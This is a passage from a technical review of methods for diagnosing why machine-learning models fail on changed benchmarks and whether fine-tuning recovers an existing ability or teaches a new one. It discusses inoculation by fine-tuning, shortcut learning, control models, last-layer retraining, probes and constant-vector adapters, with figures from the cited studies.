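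For their main results, Zou and colleagues calculated an exponent α for each of the models' weight matrices, which describes how the matrix's singular values are distributed. They counted a matrix as healthy if α was between 2 and 6. At the end of training, 78.6% of matrices were healthy with varied data, 81.3% with early repetition and 77.2% with early rewriting. They conclude that a model recovers from repetition but that narrowing the data has a lasting effect.

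A difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model of this design has about 224 such matrices, so the difference is about three matrices. Keeping the learning rate high had a far larger effect, leaving 61.2% healthy on the same varied data. However, the paper also reports more detailed differences between layers that support the same conclusion.

It is also unclear how the measure relates to ability. In a separate experiment with a model for images and text, the researchers removed repeated prompts from the training data. Average scores improved in four of five groups of benchmarks, by as much as 10.8 points, but the share of healthy matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. The fine-tuning experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, which compared scores on seen, unseen and related items, is more direct evidence that narrow training can raise scores on one benchmark without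 helping on others.

### Whether newer models lose less

In some of these tests, better models lost less performance. π0.5 tolerated larger movements of objects than the older π0, and GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three maths models, had the highest scores on every renumbered set. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one.

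These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The policies in the three robot studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the maths results come from small or medium-sized open-weight models. SpecBench used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced.

The most recent results, from November 2026, are less encouraging. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the original DeepSWE tasks, but its score fell slightly more on the modified ones. It also stated hidden rules far more often than the model it replaced. Training each new model on more benchmark-like material could raise both its ability and its fit to specific benchmarks, so the drop on modified tasks might stay the same or grow.

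## Brief fine-tuning as a diagnosis of why a model failed

Brief further training can help explain drops like those on the modified coding tasks and renumbered maths problems. Liu and colleagues proposed the four-measurement test in 2019 and called it inoculation by fine-tuning, by analogy with vaccination. The experimenter trains the model on a small amount of the material it failed on, then tests whether it still fails. The method is unrelated to the similarly named technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which elicits an unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards.

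### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a model trained on the original data.

1. Split the changed dataset into a small training part and a test part. Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000 training examples. Each smaller training set was a subset of the larger ones, so that different sizes were easier to compare.
2. Score the model on the original test and the changed test.
3. Continue training on the changed examples, with the original settings except for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
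4. Stop when the model's score on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the training examples. (A development set is data that researchers keep aside for decisions of this kind.)
5. Score the model on both tests again.

Using the original development set to decide when to stop fine-tuning saves changed examples for training and testing, and guards against the model forgetting its first task. The main result is the gap closed, calculated with the model's score on the original test before adaptation. If the score on the original test falls during adaptation, it can end up close to the score on the changed test even though the model has not fully recovered there.

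Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If fine-tuning on a few examples removes the drop in performance, they attribute the drop to the original training data. If the drop persists, they attribute it to the type of model. If the score on the original dataset falls, the two datasets conflict. For example, they may have different proportions of each label, or one may contain a shortcut that the other lacks.

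### What the first experiments found

One task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Liu and colleagues trained two networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They then used five sets of changed pairs, including a word overlap set, where the second sentence ends with "and true is true", and a negation set, where it ends with "and false is not true". The other task was SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage.

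| Change | Changed score after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Negation | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Little improvement | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch (five extra phrases after the first sentence) | Little improvement | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples, decomposable attention with 750 | Falls substantially |
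| Misleading sentence (SQuAD) | A network called BiDAF closes about 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Falls by about 7% |

For word overlap and negation, 100 examples were less than 0.03% of the original training set, so a lack of variety in that set is a convincing explanation for the failure. But all the changed sentences in each challenge set contain the same added phrase, and a model could recover by learning to ignore it. The model might still be misled by other sentences with many words in common.

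The length mismatch result is weaker evidence than it appears because ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on that set than on the original, so a chance difference of one point would change the gap closed by 40 percentage points. All of these networks predate today's large pretrained language models, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how current models would perform.

### Recovering by learning a new shortcut

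The numerical reasoning result is suspicious because a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked at the 7,596 pairs in that set and found that three rules label about 82% of them correctly, where guessing would get 33%:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
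3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

None of the rules depends on a number, so a network that learned them would close most of the gap without being able to compare two quantities. The first rule could also explain the drop in the original score. Most MultiNLI pairs presumably contain neither phrase, so a network that applied the rule to them would label nearly all of them contradictions.

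Something similar may have happened on SQuAD. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a network can avoid it by ignoring the end of the passage, but it then misses any correct answer there.

In both cases the fall in the original score was a warning, but a new shortcut doesn't always lower that score. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) put a misleading word in front of the second sentence, such as "nobody" for entailed sentences and "cats" for neutral ones. A small pretrained model's accuracy fell from 90% to 26% on entailed sentences and from 87% to 26% on neutral ones. They then fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples, half of them unchanged. Its accuracy on the changed sentences rose to 90% and 88%, and it lost less than two points on the originals.

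The attack used different words for different labels. If the fine-tuning examples did the same, the model could have appeared to recover completely by learning that "nobody" at the start means entailment. The unchanged half of the training data would have protected the original score whether the model learned this or learned to ignore the word. Putting each word in front of sentences with all three labels would show which it had learned.

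### Testing on a second version of the change

A better safeguard is to fine-tune the model on one changed dataset and test it on another that requires the same ability but lacks the first one's peculiarities. A model that has learned the ability should improve on both, whereas a new shortcut should help mainly on the first.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) applied this method to BERT, an early pretrained language model, after training it on MultiNLI. They wrote sentence templates with gaps for numbers, so that a sentence about 3 apples, for instance, entails one about "more than 2 apples". BERT's zero-shot accuracy was 40%. After fine-tuning on 10,000 such examples, it seemed to have learned the task, and with 100,000 its accuracy was nearly perfect. By the logic of this method, BERT first failed because its original training data lacked examples of numerical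 reasoning, not because of a flaw in the model.

Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on sentences containing only numbers from 30 to 49. It did much better on new sentences with numbers in that range than on sentences with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, where it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers, which would have been easy because 20 numbers form only 400 ordered pairs and each would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

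They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers, but their earlier experiment makes this doubtful. That experiment used numbers from 2 to 999, which form almost a million pairs. If the numbers were spread over that range, 100,000 examples could contain at most a tenth of the pairs, so memorising them can't explain a nearly perfect score. A more cautious conclusion is that training on a narrow range of numbers taught BERT a rule that worked only in that range.

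Rozen and colleagues also found that the kind of variety that matters depends on the task. For numbers, sentence complexity mattered little once BERT had seen 3,000 examples. When they taught BERT that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him", it coped well with verbs it had not seen in such sentences, but training on simple sentences did not fully prepare it for complex ones. An experimenter who varied only the verb would have missed this, so it is best to make several second versions, each varying one feature.

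In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) made a second version of Adversarial SQuAD by shuffling the sentences in each passage, so that the misleading sentence was no longer always last. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on three selections of adversarial examples: a random sample, only examples with a misleading sentence, and the examples on which its performance varied most during training. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The last two columns show the gap closed, calculated from these scores.

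| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Adversarial | Shuffled | Gap closed, adversarial | Gap closed, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | – | – |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 67% | 28% |
| 700 misleading only | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 73% | 39% |
| 500 most variable | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 81% | 40% |

With random examples, the model closed 67% of the gap when the misleading sentence came last but only 28% when it could be anywhere. Much of the apparent recovery therefore seems to depend on the sentence's position. The model also seems to have learned something more general, since it still closed some of the gap when the position varied.

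Two details complicate this reading. Shuffling makes a passage harder to follow, and it lowered the model's score by two points even before fine-tuning. Testing on shuffled passages without a misleading sentence would show how much of the remaining gap comes from this added difficulty. Chen and Tanrikulu also don't say whether they kept the fine-tuning examples out of the test, so memorised answers may have raised the scores on both versions.

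The last row shows why the gap-closed formula uses the original score from before adaptation. By this formula, the model closed 81% of the gap. Its final scores on SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD were almost the same partly because its SQuAD score had fallen by 2.7 points, so comparing only those two scores would overstate the improvement. Its score on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, also fell, from 49.8 to 46.9.

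### Missing and unequal labels

If nearly all the changed examples have the same label, a model can adapt by always giving that answer. Liu and colleagues mention a dataset of sentence pairs changed using antonyms, in which every pair is a contradiction. A model fine-tuned on it would learn to always answer "contradiction", and would score very well on the changed test and badly on the original. They consider the method uninformative for such data.

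A missing label can have a similar effect, and may have distorted a later study. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the pretrained language model RoBERTa that judges statements about Wikipedia tables. They edited statements to change the correct label, for example by inserting "not". Fine-tuning on 100 edited statements raised the model's accuracy on such statements from 51.5% to 57.9%, closing 37% of the gap, but lowered its accuracy on the original test from 74.9% to 67.4%. They classed this as a conflict between the two datasets and suggested that the model relies on quirks that differ between them.

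A simpler explanation is that the model became less likely to answer "neutral" after training on examples in which that answer was never right. The edited statements were all entailed or contradicted, whereas about a third of the original test is neutral. On a sample of original statements that were not neutral, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. If that sample is typical, accuracy on the neutral statements must have fallen from about 87% to 66%.

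In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues edited the tables to contradict real-world facts and again left out neutral statements. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, the model's accuracy on the original non-neutral statements fell from 72.0% to 66.1%. Missing labels can't explain this drop, which looks like the result of a real conflict between the datasets. Reporting accuracy for each label would have shown the difference between the two experiments, and including neutral statements in the fine-tuning data would have removed the missing-label problem.

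### When a model fails to adapt

If the score on the changed data doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been inadequate, most obviously because it used too few examples. BERT needed about 10,000 examples before it seemed to have learned to compare numbers. With the 1,000 that Liu and colleagues allowed, an experimenter would probably have concluded that it couldn't learn to. The networks that failed to adapt to spelling errors may also have needed more examples, since 1,000 contain only a small share of the possible misspellings.

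The result can also depend on the learning rate. Gupta and colleagues tried three learning rates, and training did not converge with the two higher ones. If they had tried only those two, they might have attributed the failure to the model.

The stopping rule can also cut training short. A model that has finished training on the original data may not improve on the original development set at all. In that case, training ends after five passes, even if the score on the changed data is still rising. With 100 examples, the model then sees only 500 in total, counting repeats.

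More training doesn't always bring steady improvement, either. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned driving models on increasing amounts of data and compared their errors with those before fine-tuning. For one model, ReCogDrive, the error on all frames fell steadily, to 87%, 73% and 64% of its starting value, but the error on frames in which the car was turning rose to 115% before falling to 91% and 79%. An experimenter who used only the smallest amount of data and looked only at turns would have concluded that fine-tuning does harm. With another model, TransFuser, small amounts of fine-tuning made the output more sensitive to darkened and compressed images. Training the final layer first, which had worked well for Kumar and colleagues' image classifiers, increased this sensitivity further.

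The rule for choosing among training runs also affects the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one with the best score on the changed data. This makes a failure more convincing, since none of the learning rates worked, but it overstates a success. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) chose the settings with the best average score on the original and changed data. This favours runs that keep the original ability, so the same model might show a conflict under the first rule and a clean recovery under the second.

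When a model still fails after brief fine-tuning, its accuracy on the fine-tuning examples can help explain why. If it still gets most of them wrong, the training settings are the likely problem. If it gets them right but fails on new items, it has memorised the examples or learned something too narrow, and more varied examples might help. Failure is good evidence of a limit in the model only if it persists with plentiful data and several training settings, and even then the changed test items may be faulty.

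### Later versions with separate scenarios and outside tests

Recent studies use more demanding tests after fine-tuning. In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read images can use chart legends. They found that Qwen3-8B was worst at matching legend entries to the right marks and reading off values. They fine-tuned one copy on examples aimed at these weaknesses and another, with the same budget, on a random sample of the benchmark's training examples. They also tested both copies on ChartQA, an existing benchmark of chart questions.

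| Fine-tuning data | LegendBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 83.8% |
| Random examples | 64.5% | 82.7% |
| Examples aimed at weaknesses | 67.7% | 84.3% |

Training on random examples shows how much a model gains from any training on this benchmark. It raised the score by 6.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain from targeted examples. Zhang and colleagues take the ChartQA results as a sign that targeted training improved the underlying ability and random training did not. The pattern supports this, but the changes of −1.2 and +0.5 points are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

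*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to robots. It tested 12 vision-language-action models on 270 simulated scenarios covering six abilities, such as spatial reasoning and combining several steps. The average success rate was 22.3%, and the best model, π0.5, scored 57.0%. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0%, despite a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO.

They then collected the scenarios in which none of the 12 models had succeeded, 27 from the ordinary test and 56 from tests that combined several disturbances. They split each group into training and test scenarios that shared no tasks or configurations, and created more variants of the training scenarios only. They fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 for each group.

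| | Ordinary scenarios | Combined disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios before variants | 21 | 45 |
| Training scenarios with variants | 104 | 225 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,200 | 11,250 |
| Test scenarios | 6 | 11 |
| Gain in score | 72.4 points | 31.8 points |

The first gain is in success rate, and the second is in a score for how much of its undisturbed performance the model keeps. For comparison, fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus, which change one factor at a time, raised the second score by only 10.9 points despite using more demonstrations.

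The separate scenarios address a weakness of the 2019 design, in which the training and test examples came from the same changed dataset and could share a template or an added phrase. A robot that had only memorised the movements for its training scenarios would fail in a test scenario with a different task and layout. The researchers also used new starting positions and random seeds to score π0.5 before and after fine-tuning. They had picked scenarios in which every model failed, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Without a new score from before fine-tuning, better luck on the retest would have looked like an effect of fine-tuning.

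The test is less independent of the training in its disturbances, because both combined the same four: a resized object, noise in the robot's movements, a shifted image and a change in the camera's vertical position. The LIBERO-Plus demonstrations did not contain this combination. The difference between 31.8 and 10.9 points may therefore mainly reflect practice on the tested combination. Testing on a different combination would be fairer, and the researchers had already selected two others for their benchmark.

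The paper also uses few test scenarios. The ordinary test has six, and the paper reports gains in all six abilities there, so each ability's gain must come from a single scenario. The 83.0-point gain in spatial reasoning, for example, was measured in only one scene, however many times the robot attempted it.

The results also don't fit neatly into the three outcomes of 2019. The paper reports no score on the original LIBERO tasks after fine-tuning, so π0.5 may have kept its earlier ability or lost some of it. And 5,200 demonstrations are much more than a brief exposure. The gain shows that π0.5 can learn to handle such scenarios, but it may have learned most of what it needed during fine-tuning.

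## Telling a recovered ability from a newly learned one

A good score after adaptation, such as π0.5's or BERT's, may reflect an ability the model already had or one it learned from the adaptation data. In an intermediate case, the model may already compute everything a task needs and lack only the step that turns it into an answer. Most tests of the difference either measure how quickly the ability appears during adaptation or restrict adaptation so severely that the model can learn little from it.

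### Counting letters with a planted shortcut

A recovered ability is easiest to tell from a newly learned one in a model whose whole training history is known. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

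Their definition of a capability doesn't depend on what the model outputs. They divide each input into a part that names the task and a part *x* that holds the data. If *f*(*x*) is the right answer, the model has the capability when, for every input that names this task, there is a layer for which

linear readout of the layer = *f*(*x*)

Under this definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the values in a layer, can extract it. A model can therefore have a capability that it never displays. The definition covers only a stated set of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add but fails on longer numbers. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised because few real abilities work on every input.

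The experiment had four steps:

1. Pretrain a model on several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a*, *b* or *c* occurs in a string.
2. Fine-tune it to count only *b*. In some of the training strings, there is always exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model can get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.
3. Test it on strings without this pattern.
4. Train it to count *a* again, and record how long that takes.

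The last step is reverse fine-tuning. If the earlier ability returns after very little training, fine-tuning probably hid it without destroying it.

The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning strings in which the planted pattern held (0%, 50%, 80% or 100%), the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about *b* (0.1%, 10% or 30%), and the learning rate in fine-tuning (a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining).

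When *b* had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings with the planted pattern. It learned to count *b* properly only with the higher learning rate and some training strings that lacked the pattern. When *b* had been more common, the model learned to count it even if most training strings contained the pattern, as long as some did not. The same fine-tuning data therefore led one model to rely on the pattern and another to count *b*, depending on how common *b* had been in pretraining.

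Jain and colleagues call the shortcut a wrapper because the model keeps its old ability to count *a* and adds a small step on top. To find the wrapper, they looked for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of *a*. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at the fine-tuned task. Choosing the neurons is itself a kind of training, because it uses examples of counting *a*, but deleting so few neurons seems unlikely to teach a network to count.

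They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from the values in one layer. In most conditions, a probe could find the number of *a*'s in the fine-tuned model about as well as in the pretrained one. But some of the information was gone from the model for which *b* had been rare and the learning rate was higher. They also compiled a counting program into a network's weights, so that they knew how it counted. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network still attended to the *a*'s.

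### A control that never had the ability

If an ability returns quickly during training, that is weak evidence by itself that the model had kept it, because the task may be quick to learn from scratch. Jain and colleagues therefore pretrained a control model to count *b*, so that it had never learned to count *a*, and then trained it to count *a* in the same way as the other models.

| Model | Training steps until it counted *a* well |
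|---|---|
| Had counted *a*; *b* was fairly common in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 |
| Had counted *a*; *b* was rare in pretraining | about 3,000 |
| Control that had counted only *b* | 4,500 |

The models in the first row relearned the task 4.5 to 45 times as fast as the control. The model in the second row relearned it only 1.5 times as fast, so its speed is much weaker evidence that the ability had survived. However, the control reached perfect accuracy only with the higher learning rate, whereas the other models also recovered with the lower one. The pruning result is also strongest for the second-row model, which is a good reason to use more than one test.

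The control is demanding because it could already count another letter and only had to redirect that skill. A network with random weights would have taken longer to learn the task, making every recovery look more impressive. Ideally, the control should match the tested model in size, amount of pretraining, related skills and everything else except the ability in question.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small models that write simple English stories. They pretrained these models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then fine-tuned them not to write twists, in three ways and at two learning rates. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. A language model judged whether each new story had a twist.

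Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before reverse fine-tuning, so their high scores afterwards don't show much recovery. The fairest comparison is with the two models that started at the same 12% as the control:

| Share of stories with a twist | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
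| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control without twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models learned faster, but the control had caught up after 3,000 steps. If the experimenter had measured only at the end, the models would have looked the same. An adaptation test that allows many training steps can therefore fail to distinguish recovery from new learning.

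The percentages are also rough. Nearly all the figures Jain and colleagues report for this test are rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each measurement used about 16 stories. If so, the differences after 30 and 300 steps amount to between two and six stories. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, is better evidence. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never got as low in the controls.

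Developers of large models rarely train a control copy with one ability left out. An earlier checkpoint of the same model, or an invented task that no model could have been trained on, can be used instead. Neither is an exact match, since an earlier checkpoint is worse at many things and an invented task may be harder or easier than the real one.

### Retraining only the output layer

If a linear readout can get the right answer from a frozen network, the network already contains the information the task needs. Image researchers test this by training a new output layer and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, as in Kumar and colleagues' linear probing.

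Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks trained normally on data with a shortcut. They discarded the output layer and trained a new one on a small, separate set in which every combination of class and shortcut was equally common. In the table, the worst group is the combination on which a network did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

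| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average fell because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the original failure came from how the output layer weighted the features. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, so other causes may explain more of the failure there.

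All of these networks had been pretrained on other data, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. To check whether features can also form during training with a shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on stacked pairs of images. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom image was harder to classify and determined the right answer. When the two images always matched in training, the networks used only the top image and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pairs. Yet when the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new output layer could still identify it with high accuracy.

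This failed when the bottom images were photographs of cars and trucks, but it worked again when 1% of the training pairs were mismatched. Those few counterexamples were enough for the network to learn features of the vehicles, even though its original output layer used them poorly.

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task with digits and photographs of cars and planes. It compared ordinary training on labels with two methods that don't use them. Self-supervised networks learn to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, and autoencoders learn to reconstruct the image. The researchers then froze each network and trained one output layer on matched pairs and another on random pairs. The table shows how often each output layer identified the vehicle; the first two columns are calculated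 from the differences the paper reports.

| Network's training | Matched pairs, original output layer | Random pairs, original output layer | Random pairs, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |

All three kinds of network scored at chance zero-shot. Replacing the output layer closed 72% of the performance gap for the self-supervised networks and 2% for those trained with labels. The self-supervised networks had features of the vehicles that the original output layer did not use, while the networks trained with labels had none that a linear layer could use.

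On natural data, the difference was less clear. In tissue slides from a new hospital, a new output layer raised accuracy by 7.4 points in networks trained with labels and by 8.8 in self-supervised ones. On satellite images, the gains in accuracy on the worst region were 6.9 and 7.3 points, and the networks trained with labels were still the most accurate. Shi and colleagues recommend scoring every network with an output layer trained on a little shifted data, so that the score reflects only the features. This is a good way to compare features, but it doesn't measure how well the finished model would do on the shifted data.

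The new output layer also learns from its training data which features to rely on, and it may not learn this perfectly. In a study that included medical images, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer can improve performance on the worst group, but that the retrained model is still susceptible to shortcuts.

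Retraining only the output layer can't supply every skill. When shape and texture conflict in an image, ImageNet networks usually classify it by texture. A ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases, and in 34.0% after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its output layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%. Much of that larger increase probably required features that the original network lacked in usable form.

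### Generalisation hidden by memorised labels

One objection to these tests is that the new output layer sees better data than the original did. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, avoided this by giving their probes only the flawed data the network had trained on.

The researchers replaced a share of the training labels, from 20% to 80% in their main comparisons, with random ones. A network trained on such data first gets better at classifying new images and then gets worse as it memorises the wrong labels. For each class, the researchers took the values in one layer for all training images with that label, right or wrong, and found the main direction of those values. They then assigned each new image to the class whose direction was closest. Late in training, this simple probe was often more accurate than the network's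 own output.

They then copied the directions from the last hidden layer into the output weights. The edited network made the same predictions as the probe, and in most cases it was more accurate than before, without further training or any corrected labels. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern design in the study, which often became less accurate when few of the labels were wrong.

This is stronger evidence of hidden information than a layer retrained on balanced data, but the probe itself may still account for some of the result. Averaging over many images cancels out random errors in the labels, so it could learn a class from noisy data even with features unrelated to the network's training.

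The results for untrained networks show that this can happen. Before any training, the networks scored at chance, but probes on their layers scored well above it. In two early layers of ResNet-18, with many wrong labels, a more flexible probe scored higher on the untrained network than the trained network ever did. In one of those layers, the probe's accuracy hardly changed as the network trained, so most of that accuracy can't come from what the network learned. A probe's score on a trained network therefore needs a baseline from an untrained one, for the same reason that reverse fine-tuning needs a control that never had the ability.

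The result depends on the probe too. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried logistic regression, the usual linear probe, trained on the same flawed labels. In many networks, the probe's accuracy on at least one layer rose and fell with the network's own accuracy. Someone using only this probe on those layers would have found little hidden generalisation.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Even with a good baseline, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model. The networks trained on matched pairs of digits contained features of the bottom image but still scored 0% on the worst mismatched pairs. A model fine-tuned to count *b*'s could also contain the number of *a*'s without being able to output it.

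To find out whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons and the model could count *a* again, which showed that those neurons had affected the answer. Copying new weights into the output layer gives weaker evidence about the original model. It shows that a network with the same features can use the information, but the original network, with its own output weights, did not use it.

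The claim that a model "already had the ability" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model already had the features the task requires, or that it could have done the task with a different prompt and no further training. Output-layer tests support only the first reading. That reading may matter most to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to fine-tune, but a user who can't change the weights needs to know whether prompting alone would work.

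### Adapting a model with one constant vector

Language models usually need more than a new output layer, so a test of the abilities they already have needs another way to limit the adaptation. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does this by making the same change to the model's internal values for every input. The study used 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters.

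They began with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *h*(*x*) stands for the values in one layer for input *x*, the change that LoRA causes is

change(*x*) = adapted *h*(*x*) − original *h*(*x*) = average change + remainder(*x*)

The change for each input consists of an average change, which is the same for all inputs, and a remainder that varies. On 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying news articles, the change for a typical input pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, with a cosine of 0.91 (1 means the same direction). That is only slightly higher than the 0.84 for a LoRA with random weights.

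Removing parts of the change is more informative. LoRA kept 85% of its accuracy gain when the researchers applied only the shared part at each adapted weight matrix. But it also kept 61% when they removed the shared part, and 75% or 84% when they removed it in other ways. On these tasks, the shared part is usually enough to produce most of the gain, but the rest of the change can also produce most of it.

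If the shared part is sufficient, we should be able to train it directly. Gröger and colleagues did this with a shift adapter, which learns one vector for each layer and adds it to the layer's values for every input. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

| Adaptation | Average accuracy, 18 models and 17 tasks |
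|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Constant vectors | 74.6% |
| LoRA | 74.5% |

A constant vector doesn't have the same effect on every answer. Let *G* be the rest of the network after the layer and *b* the vector. For a small *b*,

*G*(*h*(*x*) + *b*) ≈ *G*(*h*(*x*)) + *J*(*x*)*b*

where *J*(*x*) describes how sensitive the output is to each value in the layer. That sensitivity varies with the input. A vector that makes a model answer in French, for instance, produces a different French sentence for each question. But the vector itself contains nothing about the question, so the original network must do all the work of telling one question from another.

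Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise and that the vector only activates it. A vector trained on one task changed accuracy on the other 16 tasks by an average of −0.4 points, which suggests that the vectors don't teach a general answer format. They could still teach formats or answer labels specific to each task. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5% on DBpedia, where the model has to name the topic of an article, but only from 51% to 54% on medical exam questions. The DBpedia gain looks more like learning which labels to use than acquiring knowledge, which would fit their conclusion.

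The small number of examples needed is further evidence of recovery. In four of the models, the researchers trained vectors for styles of answer, such as French or pirate speech, and for simple operations, such as repeating the last word of the input. They tested each vector on 200 new inputs. Vectors trained on 32 examples achieved 83% of the gain from training on 80 examples for the styles, and 92% for the operations. With only 8 examples, they achieved 59% and 68%. Eight answers are too few to teach a model French, so it must already have had the ability.

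### The cipher and the lookup table

It seems that if the constant vector is enough, the model already had the ability, and if it isn't, the adaptation taught something new. Gröger and colleagues tested this criterion with two tasks that no model could have known beforehand. In the cipher task, the model replaces the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary key. In the lookup task, it answers with the word that an arbitrary table assigns to the first letter.

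The constant vectors learned both the cipher and the lookup, averaging 80% and 86% respectively on new prompts. They could also store larger tables, and the number of correct entries peaked at about 216 when the table had 300. The simple criterion therefore fails, because a vector that is the same for every input can teach a model new facts. The original network can use the input to select from what the vector contains.

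The authors separate the ability to look something up, which the model already has, from the entries in the table, which the vector has to store. They therefore add the condition that the model had the ability only if the constant vector also works on inputs unlike any in the training data. For a table, this means new keys as well as new prompts. Vectors trained on 8 examples covering 8 of the 26 letters answered 28% of the prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of the others. On the cipher, the figures were 69% and zero. By contrast, learning to answer in French from 8 examples carried over to questions the model had not seen.

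Averaging vectors provides further support for the distinction. The researchers trained three vectors, each on a separate set of 8 examples, and averaged them. Averaging should dilute what each vector stores about its own examples but preserve an ability common to all three. On the styles, the average kept 59% of the full gain, compared with 47% for a single vector. On the lookup, it kept 7%, compared with 10% for a single vector.

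This answer preserves the conclusion about French, but the conclusion now depends mostly on the choice of unseen inputs rather than on the constant vector. LoRA gave much the same result on the lookup, with 48% on letters it had seen and zero on the rest. The experimenter also has to know what the keys are, which is obvious for a table of letters but much less so for a task such as classifying legal cases, where a vector might store a few dozen useful associations between words and answers.

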